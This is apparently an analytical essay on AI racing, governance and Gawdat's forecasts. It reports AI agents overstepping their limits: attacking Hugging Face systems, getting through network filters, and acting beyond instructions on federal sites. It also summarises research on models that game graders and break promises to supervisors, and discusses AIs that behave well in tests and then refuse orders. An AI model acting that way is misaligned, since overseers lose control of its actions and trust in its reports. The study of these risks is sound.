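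Dafoe answers that it doesn't help people to give them "a naive model of what's possible". If competition pushes back against every effort in one direction, reformers should work where their efforts will have lasting effects. He responds to the constructivists' evidence by saying that the scale at which scholars work influences what they find. Those who study individual decisions see choice everywhere, while those who study centuries see broad patterns. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon while other scientists explain waves by wind and falling rocks, and they can all be right. According to a summary of the interview, he still wants coordinated international governance of AI and thinks people have some ability to steer how technologies develop.

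Whether talk of inevitability does harm depends on which game developers are in. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do, so only different payoffs would help. Dafoe's advice fits that case. In the assurance game, expectations can change which choice is better. A developer who thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain does better by restraining (2.8 against 2.6). If enough respected people say that nobody will ever hold back, and the estimate drops to 40%, the developer does better by racing (2.4 against 2.2), and the prediction will have helped cause the race. Since nobody knows for certain which game this is, forecasters who think unchecked deployment is likely should say "likely" rather than "inevitable".

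### Building AI, skipping safeguards and neglecting workers

Competition pressures developers to build AI and to skip safeguards, and it may also pressure governments to neglect displaced workers. Gawdat treats these pressures as one, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Competition puts strong pressure on labs and countries to build advanced AI. A lab that stops alone gives up its chance at the rewards of building it and reduces the danger only a little. A country that stops may be coerced by a rival with better technology, as Japan was when Commodore Perry arrived with his warships in 1853. A common rule could relieve the pressure, but it would have to cover every serious rival.

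The pressure to skip a safeguard depends on how much it slows a developer down. In Gan's scenario, a lab that moved 5% of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer would be delayed by less than three weeks over 18 months. That could still decide a very close race. But many safeguards don't affect speed. A law that forbids the police to track everyone costs AI companies some sales, but all of them lose the same opportunity, so none falls behind a domestic competitor. The law might put them at some disadvantage abroad, since security contracts helped Chinese facial-recognition firms to write more software and to export. A country could choose to bear that commercial cost, which is far less serious than being conquered.

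Competition pushes firms to displace workers, as Gawdat's example of law firms illustrates, but it doesn't force governments to leave those workers without an income. A consumption tax doesn't slow data centres, and tax competition does little to limit such a tax.

In the race models, developers hold back because a disaster would ruin them too. But mass unemployment and mass surveillance would mostly hurt other people, so a company's fear for itself gives it no reason to prevent either. The restraint would have to come from law, and companies would probably tell legislators that the country couldn't afford it. Japan's cotton spinners said this about the country's first Factory Act, which limited the working hours of women and children. Parliament passed a weak version in 1911, and it took effect only in 1916. By the mid-1930s Japan had overtaken Britain as the world's largest exporter of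 cotton cloth.

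## Have developers and states held back when rivals did not?

The race models show that restraint can be in a competitor's interest, but they can't show whether real governments and companies hold back while a rival is free to continue. Some have, though mostly in easier conditions than AI developers face.

### Technologies that people left alone

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) collects cases in which inventors, companies or states delayed or abandoned a technology that had looked promising. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early kind of internet. States started or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas wrote in a forum comment that there were about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed checking.

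These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Many of the projects were expensive or didn't work well, and Maas finds only a few in which treaties, public opinion or worries about risk seem to have been decisive. Some of the explanations are doubtful. Maas says that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better for touring, but heavy batteries with a short range probably mattered more. We also can't tell how often restraint succeeds from a list of abandoned technologies without a matching list of those that competition did force through. Maas replies that lists of abandoned technologies are probably too short, which also seems right, because people forget machines that nobody built or assume they were never viable.

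Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives civilian examples of restraint. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different species agreed to halt some of their experiments until they had safety rules. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans or genetically modify babies, even though no treaty among the major powers forbids either and both might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

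Gene editing is the best of these counterexamples to Dafoe's view that competition forces societies to adopt new technologies, but it creates less competitive pressure than AI. A country that edited embryos today would wait 20 years or more for any advantage, so its neighbours would have little to fear in the meantime, whereas a company that trains a better AI model can sell it within months. Maas similarly argues that AI is harder to hold back because it has profitable uses at every stage of development, many developers instead of one owner, and less public aversion.

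### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most of Europe kept making them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. They later tightened this to a complete phase-out, which rich countries largely finished by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

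The Montreal Protocol had less competition to overcome than it seems. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Even if the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. A country in that position is better off holding back whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't have to trust them.

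DuPont, the largest CFC producer, opposed limits for years but began supporting them in 1986, partly because it could sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and, later, funding.

Cheating was fairly easy to detect because scientists could find it from air samples, without entering a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

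### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought germ weapons were unreliable in battle and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that American research would show poorer states how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections.

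The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

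The United States gave up a whole class of weapons for two decades while its main rival built them, and suffered no obvious military harm. This contradicts the claim that no state can hold back alone. But the United States didn't know how large the Soviet programme was, and it still had nuclear weapons to protect it. An AI company or a country that stopped building advanced AI would have no such substitute.

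Weak verification hurt both sides. Some Soviet scientists assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and inspections might have corrected that belief. Governments negotiated an inspection system for much of the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. A vaccine laboratory can look much like a weapons laboratory. AI has the same problem, because the same data centre can train a safe model or a dangerous one.

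### The atomic bomb

Gawdat says in an interview with Info-Tech Research Group that his claim about the Manhattan Project comes from an AI he uses as a co-author. He asked it to read history in four languages and tell him whether Germany was developing a bomb during the project. It said no, and that the Germans had started but stopped about three and a half months later.

He is right about the main point but wrong about the details. German physicists began work on uranium in 1939, nearly three years before the German army lost interest in a bomb, and they were still trying to build a working reactor in April 1945. But the United States set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, a few months after the German army scaled back, so it ran most of its race without the rival it feared. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, seems to have left the project because Germany had no bomb.

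Gawdat also suggests that better information could have kept nuclear bombs from ever being built. This is much less convincing, because Britain had started its own project and the Soviet Union was about to. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, which suggested secret weapons research. Grace describes that silence as a way to avoid helping Germany, and it probably was useful for that, but it also alerted the Soviet Union.

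Restraint was more common after the Second World War, when most of the states that had considered building nuclear weapons decided against it. Nine states have them today. Many of those that held back had a powerful ally to protect them, and inspectors could track enriched uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make.

| | Loss from holding back alone | Detecting a cheat | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
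| CFCs | None for the United States, which gained | Fairly easy, from the air | Other chemicals |
| Biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | Very hard | Nuclear weapons |
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Possibly defeat | Very hard in wartime | None |
| Advanced AI | Large, as most developers see it | Large data centres are visible, but their work isn't | Weaker or narrower AI |

AI is closer to the wartime atomic bomb than to CFCs in how much a developer or state would lose by holding back. Detecting whether rivals are holding back is probably easier than it was with the bomb and harder than with CFCs. AI developers also trade with one another in peacetime and can talk, so the wartime case is too pessimistic a guide.

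### How rivals entered the companies' safety rules

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment, under its system of safety levels, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outran its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

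Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

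Anthropic makes some promises that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
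- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety or delay until it does.
- If any competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of the three covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the race Gawdat predicts. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

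This policy is sensible in an assurance game, since it amounts to holding back if the others do. It is also more honest than a promise the company expected to break. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of a race it expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with honesty but says it is giving up on hard commitments. In a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Anyone who believed them has reason to discount the next promise, and developers who trust each other less are more likely to race.

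OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added clauses about competitors to their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. But in 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework warned more vaguely that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

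### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI models attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a separate model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

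OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

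Besides pausing training for two weeks, OpenAI kept many other workloads on hold while it secured them, and it described "great cost and delays" to its research. It also expanded the automated monitoring of its models, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI had second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue was above $11.5 billion. In the race models, a developer slightly behind a hated rival has the most reason to cut corners. OpenAI was well behind in sales and still paused, although it may not have been behind in capability.

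Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its existing safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* added that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report. If the safeguards were as good as Anthropic thought, it had no reason to pause, so its refusal isn't clear evidence of racing.

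*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its security tests and disclosed three in which its models had reached real outside systems. The company then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. This partial slowdown seems to have been caused more by Anthropic's own incidents than by OpenAI's example.

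OpenAI's next pause came after September 20, when an AI agent in a test environment found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and OpenAI decided not to restart that training run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company also disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November) says the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

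OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than 2% of the 51 months that the common rule adds in Gan's scenario. They did not delay Astra for long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and described the safeguards for its release. OpenAI launched the model within days.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most valuable work for a few weeks without a law or an agreement requiring it. They are weaker evidence of why it stopped. Some commenters quoted in the Yicai report suspected that a "safety" pause could hide a training run that was going badly, and outsiders can't easily check. I give the company's explanation more weight than that suspicion because it included embarrassing details, but rivals deciding whether to hold back would want better proof.

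### Limiting access instead of development

Developers have also restricted who can use a model or what it can do, without slowing down. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By November it was selling the same underlying model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The restriction on Mythos has lasted for months and cost Anthropic some sales. OpenAI has taken a similar approach, and Axios reports that both companies release some models first to selected partners.

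In October 2026 The Next Web reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. In November the company released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can download them and try to teach the model what Moonshot left out, and Moonshot can't withdraw the copies. It is too early to say whether other makers of downloadable models will copy the method.

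Moonshot's decision still shows that a Chinese company was willing to give something up for safety. But the sacrifice was small, and in early December the model led a broad ranking of models with downloadable weights.

### From voluntary restraint to a common rule

By the autumn of 2026, the companies were openly asking for limits that would also apply to their rivals. According to Axios, all the leading developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's position in September. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause with other labs, but that agreement might be difficult.

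In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first threshold is or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Rivals are most likely to fight over those two details.

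A company gives up very little by asking for a common rule, so these statements are weak evidence of what it would accept. Support for specific laws is better evidence. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national safety rules and promises support for state laws until Congress acts. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the federal government to relieve companies of state AI rules, so its view of either the danger or the politics has changed.

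Some rules already bind the largest developers.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
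| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Document all models; for the most capable, also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure them |

According to TensorFeed, California's heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used a tenth as much computing. The EU also has the strongest enforcement powers of the four, because the European Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

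SB 53 legally requires a company to follow the framework it has published. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes its reasons. A cautious company therefore has an incentive to promise less. None of the three state laws limits how capable a model may be or requires a regulator's approval before training. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which equals about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

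The laws are also weaker for models that a company hasn't released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with the California and EU rules, covers models in public use but only some risks from models used internally. The Hugging Face attack began during an internal test at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes closing this gap by requiring structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement-learning run continues.

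Federal politicians have tried to override the states. A budget bill included a ban on state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. His executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York has since opened registration for the companies its act covers.

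### Could the United States and China agree, and check?

California law can't slow AI development in China. Condon reports that in September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and to coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. Agreeing to share information is much weaker than agreeing to limit what either country builds, but it could still help, because developers who underestimate a common danger have less reason to hold back.

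OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published the same week, proposes common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. These would be useful first steps because countries can't keep to a limit if they measure it differently. They don't require either country to give up any capability, which makes them easier to accept but less effective.

Khosla objects that nobody could verify a treaty, and he is probably right about many uses of AI, which can run on ordinary computers. Training the most advanced models is easier to observe because it takes many specialised chips. A site with 100,000 of them might draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Only a few companies can make the chips, so governments could also keep a register of who buys them.

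Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check snapshots from a random sample of chips against those records. If a country secretly used 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors could recognise one of these chips when they examined it, 300 random checks would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the share were 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 checks, and the total number of chips would hardly change either figure.

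Random checks miss chips that a government never registered, and many chips are already in use without any international register. Better algorithms make the problem worse because they reduce the number of chips needed. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, and a country could hide those in an ordinary office building. An agreement based on counting chips might therefore work for several years, but countries would have to keep tightening it.

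Safeguards are even harder to verify, because an inspector has to see how a company trains and monitors its models without taking its secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. OpenAI gives them a secure on-site workspace, procedures for settling disputes, and rules on when they can publish. OpenAI chose to let them in, but a treaty would need inspectors whom neither a company nor its government could turn away.

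## Would the bad years end in benevolent AI?

If no treaty stops the race, Gawdat expects it to continue until people no longer make the important decisions. He thinks this will end the bad years, though many people who worry about AI would call it a catastrophe.

### The second dilemma

Gawdat calls this stage the "second dilemma". He told Info-Tech Research Group that once one army lets AI run its war planning and missile control, its enemy can't respond in time without doing the same, so both sides take their generals out of the decision. Countries that refuse to hand over control have to side with one that has. Eventually, he predicts, a general will order his AI army to kill a million people, and the AI will refuse because it can settle the matter with the other side's AI in a microsecond. In The Singju Post's transcript, Gawdat says a full handover is "going to be our salvation", since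 the problem is human stupidity.

He is right that speed can force armies to automate. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. But speed matters less for the most serious decisions. A country that keeps nuclear missiles on submarines can survive a first strike and answer days later, so it gains little by letting a machine launch them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could make that promise at little risk to themselves, even though neither can verify the other's.

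Handing over tasks also differs from handing over goals. A general can let AI choose routes and targets and still decide whom to fight. Competition pushes armies to delegate in this way, but an army whose AI ignores orders is at a disadvantage. A general who found that his AI wouldn't attack would retrain or replace it. The competition that produces the handover therefore also favours obedient AI, which would carry out the order to kill a million people.

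Gawdat could reply that the generals might not notice in time, because an AI could follow every order in tests and then refuse the one that matters. That is possible, but people would then have lost control of an AI whose aims they had misjudged, and those aims could as easily be worse than the generals'. Gawdat needs a reason to expect the AI to be kind, and he looks for one in physics.

### Does intelligence make AI kind?

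Gawdat argues that the universe drifts from order to chaos, and that the role of intelligence is to restore order. The most intelligent beings do this most efficiently. War wastes lives and resources and leads to more conflict, so a superior intelligence would avoid it. He concludes that superior intelligence is altruistic by definition.

The physics is only partly right. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system doesn't fall. A fridge cools the food inside it by releasing even more heat into the kitchen, and intelligent beings also create order in one place by adding disorder elsewhere. But the law doesn't determine what kind of order they create or who benefits from it, and that order could be a well-run prison camp.

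Efficiency has the same problem, because it depends on what one counts as a cost. Suppose an army wants to control a valley. Negotiating would cost $50 million and kill nobody, while attacking would cost $10 million and kill 1,000 people. If the army's AI treats each death as a cost of *v* dollars, negotiating is cheaper only when *v* is above $40,000. An AI that gives deaths no weight will attack, and by its own measure that is the efficient choice. A more intelligent AI might find cheaper ways to negotiate or attack, but greater intelligence doesn't change *v*.

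Gawdat could make a better argument from the theory of bargaining. The political scientist James Fearon observed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war destroys things both sides value, so both would usually prefer some peaceful deal. If two states have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and each would lose 20 by going to war, fighting is worth 30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 30. States fight anyway, largely because they bluff about their strength or can't trust each other to keep the deal. AIs that could inspect each other's workings might overcome both problems.

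Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Groups with higher intelligence scores learned to cooperate much more when cooperation benefited them in the long run. More capable AIs may well fight each other less.

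But peace among the powerful can be terrible for everyone else. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria reduced the risk of war among themselves by each taking a piece of Poland. The bargain was efficient for the three of them. People whose labour has lost its value and who have no weapons could be in Poland's position when two AIs negotiate.

The standard reply to anyone who expects intelligence alone to make an AI kind is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, which helps an agent reach its goal whatever that goal is. He adds that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals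 unchanged and acquiring resources. An AI could therefore take land and energy that people need without being hostile to them.

This is a claim about what is possible. It refutes Gawdat's "by definition", but an AI company could still build AIs that are kind.

Some philosophers think that intelligence leads towards moral knowledge. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that can carry people further than they meant to go. I know my own pain is bad because of how it feels. If yours feels the same, I need a reason to think it matters less, and "because it isn't mine" is a weak one. If moral truths exist the way mathematical truths do, a mind much better than ours at mathematics might also be better at finding moral truths.

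Intelligence would make an AI benevolent only if moral truths exist, intelligence is enough to discover them, and knowing them motivates the AI to act on them. The last condition is the most doubtful, since people often know what is right and do something else. An AI that feels no pain might also lack the experience that Singer's argument starts from. And an AI could plan a war brilliantly while ignoring moral truths, even if ignoring them means it isn't fully rational, as a defender of the argument could reply.

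Even a sincerely moral AI might not be benevolent toward people. It might conclude, for instance, that the world's resources would do more good supporting billions of happy digital minds than supporting humans. Singer's argument gives some grounds for hope, but hardly enough to justify giving an AI control of the missiles.

### Raising Superman

Gawdat describes another route to a good ending, which he calls "raising Superman". Superman arrives on Earth with enormous powers, and his adoptive parents determine whether he becomes a hero or a villain. Gawdat says that training data shapes an AI more than code does. He argues that if enough people show that they are decent, AI will learn that the headlines don't represent most people and will take after the decent majority.

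This is hard to reconcile with the argument from entropy. If intelligence made AI altruistic by definition, its upbringing wouldn't matter. Gawdat presents good parenting as a way to shorten the bad years and the handover as a guarantee if parenting fails, but if upbringing does matter, a handover to a badly raised AI could be a disaster.

A good example set online would also have very little influence. A long interview comes to perhaps 20,000 tokens, or one part in 750 million of a 15-trillion-token training set, and the developer decides what to include. After this training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at tasks, a process more like sitting millions of exams than having parents, to extend Gawdat's comparison.

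Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how those exams affect a model's motives. They measured reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues its developers' goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that considers cheating on a programming task, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and does the work properly.

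To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by using a tool they had promised a supervisor not to use.

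| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often stated the conflict in its written reasoning and broke the promise anyway, so recognising a moral conflict did not lead it to behave morally. The models also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless questions of coding style. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number. The model noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

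These results come mainly from one training run of a model that is no longer new, and the size of the trend varied from test to test. They also don't show how the released o3 behaves, since it had safety training. In December, vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). That was a project for a short course, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

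The variety of the training may explain some of the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. For example, if a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets all 1,000 rounds of practice. If the rounds are spread over 100 kinds of task, each such trick gets about 10, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards still gets 1,000.

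Sincerely trying to help also works across many tasks, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions, but the grader's mistakes do. If the grader is wrong about 5% of tasks, a model that always does what people want scores 95% and a perfect reward-seeker scores 100%. Real graders make mistakes, and models find them. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models placed in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as playing down problems with their work. But Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it far from certain that AIs will develop such motives, partly because developers have techniques that make good motives score nearly as well.

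A reward-seeking AI behaves well while someone competent is grading it. After a full handover, either nobody competent is grading it or the AI controls the grading. This is a problem for Gawdat's forecast, because the AI would lose its reason to behave well just when he expects utopia to begin.

Some evidence also supports Gawdat. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a model for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, in realistic scenarios, improved its behaviour on many other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model, but found much weaker results on others. So upbringing probably can improve an AI's character. But the few people who design that upbringing work for the companies that Gawdat accuses of raising a villain. To change how AI is trained, the public would need to influence those companies,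 through laws or otherwise.

### Could the bad years become permanent?

Unless AI ends the bad years, they will last until people end them. Suppose an oppressive system has a 5% chance of falling each year. It has an even chance of lasting more than about 13.5 years, which happens to fall within Gawdat's 12 to 15. If AI cut the annual chance to 0.5%, the figure would be about 138 years. Oppressive regimes have usually ended because the ruler died, rivals outperformed them, their own forces refused to obey, or the economy stopped working for the people it relied on. AI could make each of these less likely to end a regime.

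In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died because their successors were less committed. He had argued on the economics site Econlib (2005) that to keep up with freer rivals, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to outside ideas, which weaken their faith in the system. He therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession, and any move towards world government, which would remove the rivals. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

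An AI trained to hold the founder's views would be an ideal successor. But Caplan assumes that such regimes depend on their leaders' convictions, and this seems too simple given North Korea's history. It has passed power from father to son twice without softening much, despite bordering a far richer and freer South Korea. It has also become too poor to impose its system on anyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that, to last, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change, all of which is very hard.

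*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that a regime could use AI to preserve a detailed set of goals, and keep institutions pursuing them, for millions of years or more. People forget or reinterpret goals, and eventually die, but digital information can be copied and checked for errors. If each copy of a piece of data has a 0.1% chance of being corrupted in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three copies are corrupted that year is about 3 in a million. With seven copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about 1 in 29 billion. An institution could restore an uncorrupted AI from storage whenever a newer one began to drift from the original goals, and use AIs to enforce its rules.

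This argument assumes that someone can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, and that no rival is strong enough to interfere. The evidence on reward-seeking suggests that nobody can make AI fully reliable in this way yet. Storing a goal is also easier than applying it to situations its author never imagined. The paper is about what is feasible, so a very long lock-in could be possible but still unlikely.

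Lock-in needn't be bad, since the same methods could protect a constitution or a bill of rights. Gawdat's utopia would need some form of lock-in to last. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who is in charge when the technology arrives, and under his forecast those people would have spent a dozen years watching and controlling everyone else.

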